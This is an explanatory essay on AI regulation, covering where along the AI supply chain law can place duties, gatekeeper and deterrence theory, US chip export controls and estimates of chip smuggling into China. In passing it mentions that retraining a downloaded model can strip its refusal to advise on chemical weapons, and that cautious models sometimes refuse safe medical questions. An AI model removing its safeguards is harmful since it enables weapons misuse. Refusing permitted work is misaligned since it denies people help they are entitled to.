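# Where to regulate AI: hardware, data, outputs or distribution

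## The AI production chain and what a point of control is

AI regulation is the use of law to govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). Such a law has to place a duty on someone, and there are many candidates because many companies help produce a chatbot or an image generator. One company designs the chips, another manufactures them, and a third installs them in data centres and rents them out. Others collect the training data, build the model, build it into an app and distribute the app's output. A legislator worried about faked photographs could put a duty on almost any of these companies, or on the person who typed the request.

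Legislators have tried most of the options at once. American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 became law (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). The press calls all of them "AI legislation", but they deal with problems as different as deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people), biased decision software and AI systems that escape control. Telling the bills apart takes some knowledge of how an AI system is made and who handles it.

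### Training, weights and access

In 2020 Ben Buchanan summarised modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The sentence comes from *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The triad is data, algorithms and computing power. People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations or in chips.

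Buchanan's example is GPT-3, a text generator from the company OpenAI that is small by the standards of 2026. Its engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. They set up an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable numbers and gave it one task, predicting the next word. During training, which took days, the program repeatedly predicted a word, compared it with the actual next word, and adjusted the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely next time. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, and they fit in a file that anyone who has it can run, copy or change.

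Running a finished model to get an answer is called inference. Training happens in a few long bursts, while inference happens every time someone asks a question. The distinction matters more for law than it used to. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall that when regulating models by their compute was first proposed, the standard view was that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, took roughly 99 percent of the training budget. The rest went to post-training, in which developers shape the model's behaviour, for instance by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. By mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent. Since OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024, developers have also let models work on a question for longer before answering, which improves the answers but uses more compute at inference.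 Training compute is therefore a weaker guide to what a model can do than it once was.

A developer with a finished model can let other people use it in two ways. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, so the provider can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI as examples of full release and OpenAI as an example of restricted access, though one firm can do both with different models.

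A developer cannot recall a model file that thousands of people have downloaded, and those people can alter it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who trains a model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a second party who retrains it to override the refusal. People who download a model also don't need one of the big cloud companies to run it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports Alexander's argument that this makes controls on those companies partly obsolete.

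### The links and who occupies them

People usually picture the AI industry as a chain, where "upstream" means closer to the chips and data and "downstream" means closer to the use and spread of the result. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the chain into seven stages.

Chip companies are at the top of the chain. Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the specialised chips for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Cloud providers come next. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud run data centres full of these chips and rent out time on them, and most developers train and run their models there.

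Data arrives by a separate route. Some comes from large scrapes of the web, such as C4. Some comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, or from specialist firms such as Scale AI and Mercor, which supply labelled examples. Many of the people whose work ends up in the data, such as novelists, photographers and forum users, never dealt with any of these firms.

Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI use the chips and data to train models. Application companies turn those models into products, such as HireVue's software for screening job applicants, Character.AI's chatbots and Cursor's tools for programmers. Some of these companies use a model unchanged, while others retrain or extend it. Williams and colleagues call the latter downstream developers, a growing group that ranges from individuals to large corporations.

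The next stage is platforms, including the social networks that carry AI output to an audience. Curl and Rozenshtein also put online marketplaces and odd-job sites in this stage, because someone carrying out a plan written by a language model may need to buy chemicals or hire couriers. Users come last in their scheme. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add the recipient, who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it, such as a woman depicted in a faked photograph.

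"Chain" is a fairly heavy simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to identify who supplies, funds or works with whom. It counts one organisation as upstream of another when the first provides inputs that materially enable the second's AI work. By that definition, the network has loops. Users' data flows back to improve the models they use, and company A can invest in B, B in C, and C in A.

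The same data gives a rough idea of which parts of the chain are most concentrated. The chips and compute part of the network includes 740 companies, but the ties between them are as concentrated as if about 18 companies shared them equally. The equivalent figure is about 28 out of 1,204 for models and about 38 out of 559 for data. These figures are based on counts of reported relationships, not weighted by the money involved, and coverage is best around the 36 model developers from which the search started.

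One company can also occupy several links in the chain. Curl and Rozenshtein's example is Google, which is a cloud provider (Google Cloud), a data supplier (through YouTube), a model developer (Google DeepMind) and an application company (Gemini). It also appears on their list of chip designers, and it distributes AI videos that people post on YouTube, which brings its roles to six. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that lawmakers should regulate each role, whoever performs it. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the large developer as a whole, since some dangers, such as a badly guarded technical secret or an unvetted employee, come from the firm rather than from any particular model. The disagreement matters in practice because a duty on cloud providers to identify their big customers does little when the customer is another department of the same company.

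Inconsistent legal terms make this harder to follow. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out the three main roles in the European Union's AI Act: providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Reed and colleagues instead use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model for a particular purpose, and they call the Act's deployer a "user". A bank that buys a chatbot is therefore a deployer under the Act but a user in their paper.

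### What a point of control is

The phrase "point of control" comes from internet law. Zittrain (2003), in *Internet Points of Control*, followed a piece of data through five phases: its source, the source's internet service provider, the networks in the middle, the recipient's service provider and the recipient's computer. Early American efforts against illegal pornography and copyright infringement had concentrated on the source. This was difficult because some people were hard to identify or lived abroad, and ordinary individuals carried on because so many others were doing the same.

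Pennsylvania regulated a different phase. Its law let the attorney general obtain a court order requiring a service provider to block Pennsylvanians' access to a site with illegal pornography, even though the provider had neither made the material nor put it online. The harm and the pictures were the same as before, but the duty fell on a different party, so the engineering problems and legal objections were different too.

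AI law needs both Buchanan's triad, which describes how something is made, and Zittrain's account of how a message travels, because a legislator can intervene while a company is building a model and again while people are sharing what the model produces.

A point of control is an actor or object in the AI chain that a rule places requirements on and that someone checks for compliance. Examples include a cloud provider that must identify its customers, a chip whose location an inspector verifies, and an image file that must carry a mark showing its origin.

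A rule's point of control is easy to confuse with the harm lawmakers want to prevent and with the trigger, the fact that decides who or what the rule covers. The three can differ widely, as four American examples show. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the cloud-reporting plan and the Take It Down Act; Ball and Ramakrishnan analyse the California and Texas bills.

| Rule | Harm | Trigger | Who must act |
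|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-reporting plan (executive orders of 2021 and 2023) | Foreign adversaries developing dangerous AI anonymously on US servers | A foreign customer's use of compute above a threshold | The cloud provider, by reporting the customer |
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Mass casualties, or damage above $500 million | A model's training compute and its cost, above set amounts | The model's developer, by filing a safety plan and taking reasonable care |
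| Texas's HB 1709 (2025 bill) | Discrimination | Use of AI in decisions that materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs | Developers, distributors and business users, by writing risk plans and impact assessments |
| Take It Down Act (2025) | Sexual images that people share without the subject's consent | A notice to the platform | The platform, by removing the image |

In the cloud-reporting plan, the customer's behaviour triggers the rule, but a different company has to act. A training threshold, meaning an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, is also only a trigger, and the duties can fall on the developer, the cloud provider or, in principle, anyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a statute could use a property of one model as its trigger and regulate the whole firm, including matters unrelated to that model. Instead of using compute, their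 sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI.

The distinction helps in reading criticism of compute rules, much of which is aimed at the trigger. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan object that OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding while almost certainly falling below the threshold in SB 1047. That is a strong reason to doubt compute as the measure, but it doesn't settle whether the developer is the right party to write the safety plan.

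Reed and colleagues explain why it is hard to choose which party to regulate. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not what customers will do with them, while users know what they are doing with a model but may not know how it fails. Because no party sees the whole chain, a law that places every duty on one of them makes that party answerable for things it does not know about or control.

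### Two senses of "distribution"

People in AI policy use "distribution" to mean either spreading a model or spreading what it produces. A developer who uploads weights for anyone to download is distributing a model, and Cen and colleagues describe OpenAI serving its models through Google Cloud as part of its distribution strategy. Someone who posts a generated video on a social network is distributing a model's output.

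The two kinds of distribution involve different parties, and a legal order can achieve different things in each. If a social network deletes a faked picture, the model that made it can make another within seconds. Taking a model's weights off a website removes neither the pictures the model has already made nor the copies of the weights on people's own machines. Meta does both kinds of distribution, since it has published model weights and also runs Facebook and Instagram. A proposal to "regulate distribution" could mean either one.

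### Five test cases

Anyone who favours a particular point of control ought to be able to say how it would fare in each of these situations.

1. A firm in a rival state wants to train a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as the best in existence, and needs foreign chips to do it. The Chinese company ByteDance, according to a news report in the data of Cen and colleagues, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could get permission to sell them in China.

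2. Someone takes ordinary photographs of a private person, uses an image model to turn them into a sexual picture, and posts it where her colleagues will see it. The maker is anonymous, and the model may have run on a hosted service or on a computer at home.

3. A developer's tests suggest that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, one of the dangers that Williams and colleagues associate with more capable models. Nearly everyone who would ask the model about biology is a student, a doctor or a researcher.

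4. Operatives of a foreign government use AI to write forged official documents and release them through accounts that hide who runs them. Many of the people who pass the documents on believe they are real.

5. A developer copied a large number of books without asking their authors and trained a model on them. By the time the authors suspect it, the model is on sale and the training data is somewhere they cannot look.

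## What makes a point of control work

In each of the five cases, several parties could do something about the harm, so a legislator needs criteria for choosing among them. Writers on AI policy have taken their criteria mostly from arms control, tort law and criminology. Some are about how easy a thing is to control, and others are about who should bear the burden. A point of control can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

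### Four properties

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the ingredients of an AI system by how well a government could control each one. An ingredient is detectable if outsiders can find out who has it or is using it, and excludable if someone can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable if people can measure how much of it there is. Its supply chain is concentrated if it comes from only a few suppliers. The comparison covers Buchanan's triad, talent (skilled people) and the trained model.

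| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgement as of February 2024. They concede that they looked only at deep learning, the compute-intensive kind of AI behind today's chatbots, and that this biases the analysis towards finding compute important.

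Compute rates highly because it is physical and large. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The data centre around it can cost billions of dollars, needs permits and usually shows up on satellite images. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and a chip running one customer's job can't run another's at the same time. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Chip production is also concentrated. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 percent and TSMC's share of advanced manufacturing at about 90 percent. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what is running inside it, and most data centres do plenty of work unrelated to AI.

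Data and algorithms are information, so people can easily copy them once they are public, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict RSA, a method of encryption, and failed. A company can still keep a dataset to itself, which is presumably why data scores "medium" on excludability. Talent scores badly on quantifiability because nobody has a good measure of it. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers. Governments also have limited power over where people work and what they think about, apart from tools such as visas.

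The supply of trained models is concentrated because only tens of organisations work at the frontier. But one copy of a model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips, so an outsider will struggle to find it. The "medium" rating for excludability seems to average two opposite situations, hosted access and open-weight release, which a legislator would do better to treat separately.

The compute column is the most outdated, because it assumes that dangerous abilities take a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues saw this assumption weakening in 2024, since better algorithms reach a given level of performance with fewer operations each year. They expected the most capable models to keep needing the most compute, which would keep those models controllable even as older abilities needed less. Compute controls can also miss specialised models. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes better than people do,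 and its training took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

A high score also doesn't mean that control would prevent the harm in question. By 2024, the image generator Stable Diffusion could already run on a phone, though slowly, so a government could track every data-centre chip on earth without affecting the person who made the faked sexual picture.

### Gatekeepers

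A gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent a wrong by refusing its service to the wrongdoer. The classic treatment is Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, which asks when the law should make such a party liable for misconduct that it neither committed nor mainly profited from. Kraakman had accountants and lawyers with fraudulent clients in mind. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, carried the analysis over to the internet and lists Kraakman's four conditions:

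1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
2. The gatekeeper has little or no reason of its own to step in.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Suppose the maker of the faked picture used a hosted image service. The maker is anonymous, so the threat of a penalty may not be much of a deterrent. The service can refuse the request, and because it already handles every request, checking for this one takes relatively little extra work. Whether the law needs to add anything depends on how much the service already fears a scandal. If the maker instead runs a downloaded model at home, the picture would exist even if the service refused every such request. Regulating the service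 then fails the reliability condition, and a legislator has to look further along the chain, at the site where the maker posts the picture.

Kraakman also distinguished three roles. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone has a long relationship with a client and monitors their conduct. Chaperoning takes the most knowledge and costs the most. In AI, a cloud provider that reports large foreign customers is a whistleblower, a chip seller that refuses buyers on a list is a bouncer, and a company that monitors how customers use its hosted model is close to a chaperone.

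Badly designed gatekeeper duties can discourage the behaviour they are meant to produce. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases from the 1990s. CompuServe, an early online service, escaped liability for a newsletter on its system because the court believed the company had no way to screen uploads. Its rival Prodigy screened its message boards, so the court in its case held it to a publisher's stricter standard. That court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to be more passive. An AI company that logs and reviews its users' requests could face the same choice.

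Kraakman also counted the inconvenience to innocent customers as a drawback of gatekeeping. A gatekeeper that faces heavy penalties for every wrongdoer it lets through, but none for turning away honest people, will turn away too many of them.

### The least-cost avoider

Tort law, which compensates people for wrongs done to them, starts from the principle that liability should fall on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider.

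Applying the principle is harder. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a user who relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful about medicine, and the company that built the product could have added warnings or guardrails. A platform that spread the answer could have labelled or filtered it, and the user could have checked it.

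Checking an answer takes one person a few minutes, but millions of people would have to do it every time they asked anything, and many of them came to the chatbot because they didn't know how to check. The developer can fix the problem once for everybody, but cautious models sometimes refuse safe questions on sensitive topics, and a nurse asking about an overdose needs an answer. The company between the developer and the user knows whether it is selling to hospitals or to teenagers, so it can set the level of caution more accurately than the developer can, though it may not know how the model tends to fail. Price and Cohen, two legal scholars whom Curl and Rozenshtein cite, concluded that neither the developer nor the hospital is exactly the cheapest avoider when medical AI causes harm.

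As a rule of thumb, Curl and Rozenshtein hold developers and the companies that deploy the model responsible for unpredictable failures, such as false answers, and users responsible for deliberate misuse. For material that is harmful in any setting, they suggest it may make sense to hold everyone in the production chain liable for the whole loss.

The least-cost avoider principle stops being useful when misuse is deliberate. A forger can avoid forgery at no cost by not doing it, so the forger is always the least-cost avoider. That doesn't help if the forger is a foreign intelligence officer whom no court can reach. Kraakman's conditions are meant for cases like this, where the party who should have prevented the harm won't and the law can't make them.

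### Why upstream rules are blunter

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the further upstream a rule applies, the less precisely it can target harmful uses. They reason that the same input serves good and bad uses, that whether a use is harmful depends on its context, and that only people downstream can see that context. If all three premises hold, an upstream rule must either allow both kinds of use or block both.

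The premise about inputs is strongest for chips. Controls that deny a country advanced chips hold back its medical research and climate modelling along with its weapons programmes. The premise is also strong for general-purpose models, since the same ability lets them write phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and ordinary marketing copy. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, agree that cutting off access is a blunt instrument, but reply that it can at least be limited to a small share of chips. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule limited to those chips leaves almost everyone's computing alone, although it still can't separate good uses of the chips it covers from bad ones.

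Most of the AI outputs people worry about are harmful only in some contexts. A detailed conversation about viruses could help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, and a fake speech by a politician may be a fraud or a joke. Child sexual abuse material is the standard exception, because producing it is harmful regardless of who asks for it or why.

That exception supports only some upstream rules. A developer can remove abuse images from its training data, and a hosted service can refuse every request for them, without asking about anyone's purpose. A chipmaker cannot do either, because the chips that produce these images also produce everything else. So even when a harm is the same in every context, the duty has to fall on someone who can tell the harmful material from the rest. Curl and Rozenshtein's general advice that upstream rules suit context-independent harms seems too broad to apply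 to chips here.

People upstream can also see some of the context. A cloud provider can see that a customer is renting thousands of chips and can ask who the customer is. Someone running a model at home sees the full context but has no reason to report it. Sastry and colleagues add that downstream rules can miss severe harms altogether. Thieves can steal a model's weights and run them where no regulator is looking, and a dangerous virus design can spread well beyond the conversation that produced it. They conclude that governments should reserve compute controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for the damage afterwards, which means accepting a blunt rule in those cases because the alternative is acting too late.

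### Verifiability

Verifiability is how reliably an outsider can tell whether a regulated party is complying with a rule when that party may be hiding violations. It depends on at least four things, although people often describe a rule as either verifiable or unverifiable.

How easily a rule can be checked depends partly on the exact claim being checked. An inspector can check "This company owns 10,000 chips" by counting. Checking "This company did not use them to train a model above the legal limit" requires knowing what the chips computed. "This model did not learn from my book" concerns a process that ended months ago on someone else's machines. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly say that it is easy to check that a developer submitted a model for review, while checking that the developer's internal safety practices match its public promises takes audits, investigations or whistleblowers.

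It also matters who does the checking. A regulator needs legal authority, technical staff and a budget. A cloud provider already measures its customers' usage to bill them, but it has a financial incentive to approve their requests. Rival states want proof of compliance without giving up secrets. Nuclear inspectors have faced that problem for decades, and engineers built them "information barriers", which confirm that a warhead meets the terms of an agreement and reveal nothing else about it. Sastry and colleagues describe something similar for AI as a research goal, perhaps a single yes-or-no signal that a computation followed the rules.

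How well a check works also depends on who is trying to evade it. A check that works on a careless company may fail against one that has hired engineers to defeat it, and may fail badly against a government. Any figure for a check's reliability should therefore come with a description of the opponent.

Every check makes two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 cloud customers, 10 of whom are hiding forbidden training runs, and the screening misses 10 percent of violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent customers. It finds 9 violators and flags about 100 innocent companies, so only about one flagged customer in twelve has done anything wrong. That may be fine if flagged customers only get a phone call, but the rule will do a lot of damage if they immediately lose service. The same arithmetic applies to programs that guess whether AI wrote a student's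 essay.

### Detection and penalties

Checking matters because a penalty only works on people who expect to get caught. Suppose a company can gain $10 million by breaking a rule that carries a $50 million fine. The expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the gain only if that chance is above 20 percent. (If the company also has to hand back the gain when caught, the threshold falls to about 17 percent.) At a 5 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $200 million.

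The chance of detection depends on how good the check is and how often it is run. If a test catches nine violators in ten, but the regulator can only afford to test one company in five, the chance of catching a violator is 18 percent. In this example, a company that cares only about money would break the rule.

In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. Research on crime suggests that people don't behave that way. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review found that even draconian punishment deters little when criminals see only a slim chance of getting caught. In *Deterrence*, a later restatement, Nagin writes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of what follows. One of the studies behind this found that young people's offending in Florida barely changed when they turned 18, even though they then faced much harsher courts. In a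 randomised trial, by contrast, the near-certain prospect of even a short time in jail got many people who owed court fines to pay. Nagin concludes from the trial that the consequence still has to hurt, though it needn't be extreme.

All of this evidence concerns individuals, many of them young men, rather than AI companies. A firm with a legal department may follow the formula more closely than a car thief does. Still, Curl and Rozenshtein reasonably infer that money spent on monitoring may deter more than higher statutory penalties. Neither will collect a $200 million fine from a small company that can't afford it or a foreign government that refuses to pay. Against a government, the useful points of control are those where someone can physically withhold something.

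### Displacement

Displacement happens when a regulated activity moves to a supplier, country or tool that the rule does not cover. Kraakman's reliability condition already accounts for this, since a gatekeeper is of little use if the wrongdoer can switch to another one.

In 2005, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software used for music piracy. Zittrain observes that the decision had no practical effect on the distribution and use of that kind of software. Newer file-sharing programs often had no central website or service behind them, which left copyright owners with fewer points of control because there was no longer a company to sue or shut down.

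Chip rules have produced several kinds of displacement. Sastry and colleagues report that Chinese buyers facing US export controls turned to smuggling, to chips just outside the controls and to rented cloud computing. The controls also give buyers a long-term reason to build a supply chain without American parts, which would leave the United States with less to control. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the efficient models of the Chinese company DeepSeek may partly result from the chip shortage. They also note that other analysts think fears of a home-grown Chinese chip industry are overblown.

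A rule can be worth having even if some activity moves elsewhere, as long as moving is slow or expensive. Barriers to entry therefore matter as much as the number of suppliers. Extreme-ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer that ASML turns away will have no comparable supplier for years. Someone refused by an image service may need only an afternoon to download a model. It also matters where the activity goes, because if strict rules bind only the large, careful companies, customers may move to careless ones and the regulator will see less than it did before.

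### Concentration of power

The features that make a point of control effective also make it valuable to whoever controls it. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that officials with broad authority to cut off access to computing could use it against companies that the governing party dislikes, or as leverage in unrelated disputes. Some researchers propose chips that a regulator could disable remotely, but Sastry and colleagues point out that an attacker who took over the mechanism could also disable them.

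Private gatekeepers gain power over the businesses they police. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) studies American regulators that make large firms inspect and discipline the businesses those firms deal with. This helps agencies that are short of money, but Van Loo warns that bad design would give the firms broad authority without accountability. A cloud provider that decides which AI developers look suspicious would have such authority, sometimes over its own competitors.

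Scholars disagree about whether big companies are easier to regulate. *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, notes a body of research suggesting that they are, because large firms are more visible and have more to lose from a scandal. Tim Wu, a competition scholar, has argued that concentrated industries also lobby better and capture their regulators. These can both be true of the same industry. For example, inspectors could easily monitor three chip designers, but so few companies could also easily agree on what to lobby for.

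Sastry and colleagues want legal limits to accompany any compute control, preferably in the statute itself. These limits include restrictions on what information a regulator can demand and whom it can bind, public reports, a review of thresholds at least once a year, and the right to challenge decisions in court. The right to go to court may help least when a control takes effect quickly, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at once and a start-up without computing power may fail before the hearing.

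## Chips: export controls and checking where hardware goes

Governments control chips more tightly than any other input to AI, mainly because supply depends heavily on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. A country that loses access to one of these firms has to find a substitute or do without.

Nvidia's position is the least secure of the three. Google develops its own AI chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom. Epoch AI, a research group, puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, the 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. This competition matters less for export control than it might seem, because Google and Broadcom are also American companies.

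TSMC is not an American company, but the United States reaches it through the foreign direct product rule. If a factory abroad uses American technology to make certain chips, selling those chips can require an American licence. But a dominant chipmaker is only useful as a point of control if it knows who its customers are. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

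### From the 2022 controls to the November 2026 rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and supercomputers, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the controls a year later.

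The controls apply to chips above set performance levels, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. The US government relented in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended chip export licensing to most of the world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, sorted countries into tiers and also controlled the weights of some closed models. Countries in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, each got a cap on chip imports for 2025 to 2027. BIS set the cap in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of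 about 15,800, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap at about 50,000 H100s per country.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, but left it in the regulations for another eighteen months. During that time, exporters had to guess which parts of the rule still reflected BIS's thinking.

BIS then loosened the controls on China. Its rule of 15 January 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell them to China. It now decides case by case, for chips below 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed, if the exporter certifies several things:

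- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own chips.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, by sampling if it likes, to confirm the chips' capabilities.
- The buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely.

American officials can easily verify the laboratory test, which happens in the United States before the chips leave, but they have little means of checking the screening, which happens afterwards in a Chinese company's data centre.

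The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip by then, but 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still mainly used chips of its generation as of December 2025, according to the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. China has nonetheless been slow to take the offer. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 while Beijing held back approval for large-scale imports.

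The newest rule tightens export controls again. BIS filed it for publication on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It covers what BIS (2026) calls "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", the administration's name for AI chips and servers. Earlier controls restricted where chips could go but generally let a Chinese company rent the same chips in a third country, and the new rule addresses that gap.

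Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the rule's main terms. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after buying its chips, and data centres already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

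The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for customers headquartered in the United States. The Commerce Department believes these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS also made it harder for factories to show that an advanced chip ordered by an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. Huawei allegedly exploited the weakness of the earlier check at TSMC. BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule as well, including the category for model weights.

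The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change. Much will depend on the meaning of "know", because the duty of whoever sells or transfers the chips depends on who someone else's customers are.

### How many chips get through

There are only estimates of how many chips reach China in breach of these rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. This is presumably the estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a central figure of 466,000 chips and a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many of these chips are newer and faster than the H100, so Epoch AI's central figure is equivalent to 660,000 H100s in computing power, or about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

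Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways and combined the results. One method starts outside China, with chips that leave the legal supply chain. The researchers listed every public allegation from indictments and investigative journalism, which came to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s. They lowered this figure because some allegations may be false or overstated and some chips may never have arrived. They then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which brought the estimate to about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

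The other method starts with vendors in China, who can legally sell these chips and advertise them. Journalists' reports suggested that 38 to 150 vendors were operating in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying these figures and adding an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors gave an estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

The least certain figure is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discount for false allegations, allegations worth 300,000 H100s would imply a total of 375,000 if 80 percent of smuggling came to light, or 3 million if only 10 percent did. Epoch AI acknowledges that there isn't enough evidence to tell which is closer.

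Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power in the listed allegations, and no court has settled either. In one, the US Justice Department charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of that to China, though it alleges that most of the servers went there. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

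Three groups have published comparable estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) made the earliest, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk projected it to 2025. Epoch AI compares the estimates as follows, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
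| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

The agreement among these three figures is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its vendor calculation from CNAS.

Trade records are a better check because they don't depend on anyone getting caught. According to a comparison in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collection, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A sixfold gap in this product is suspicious, even though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

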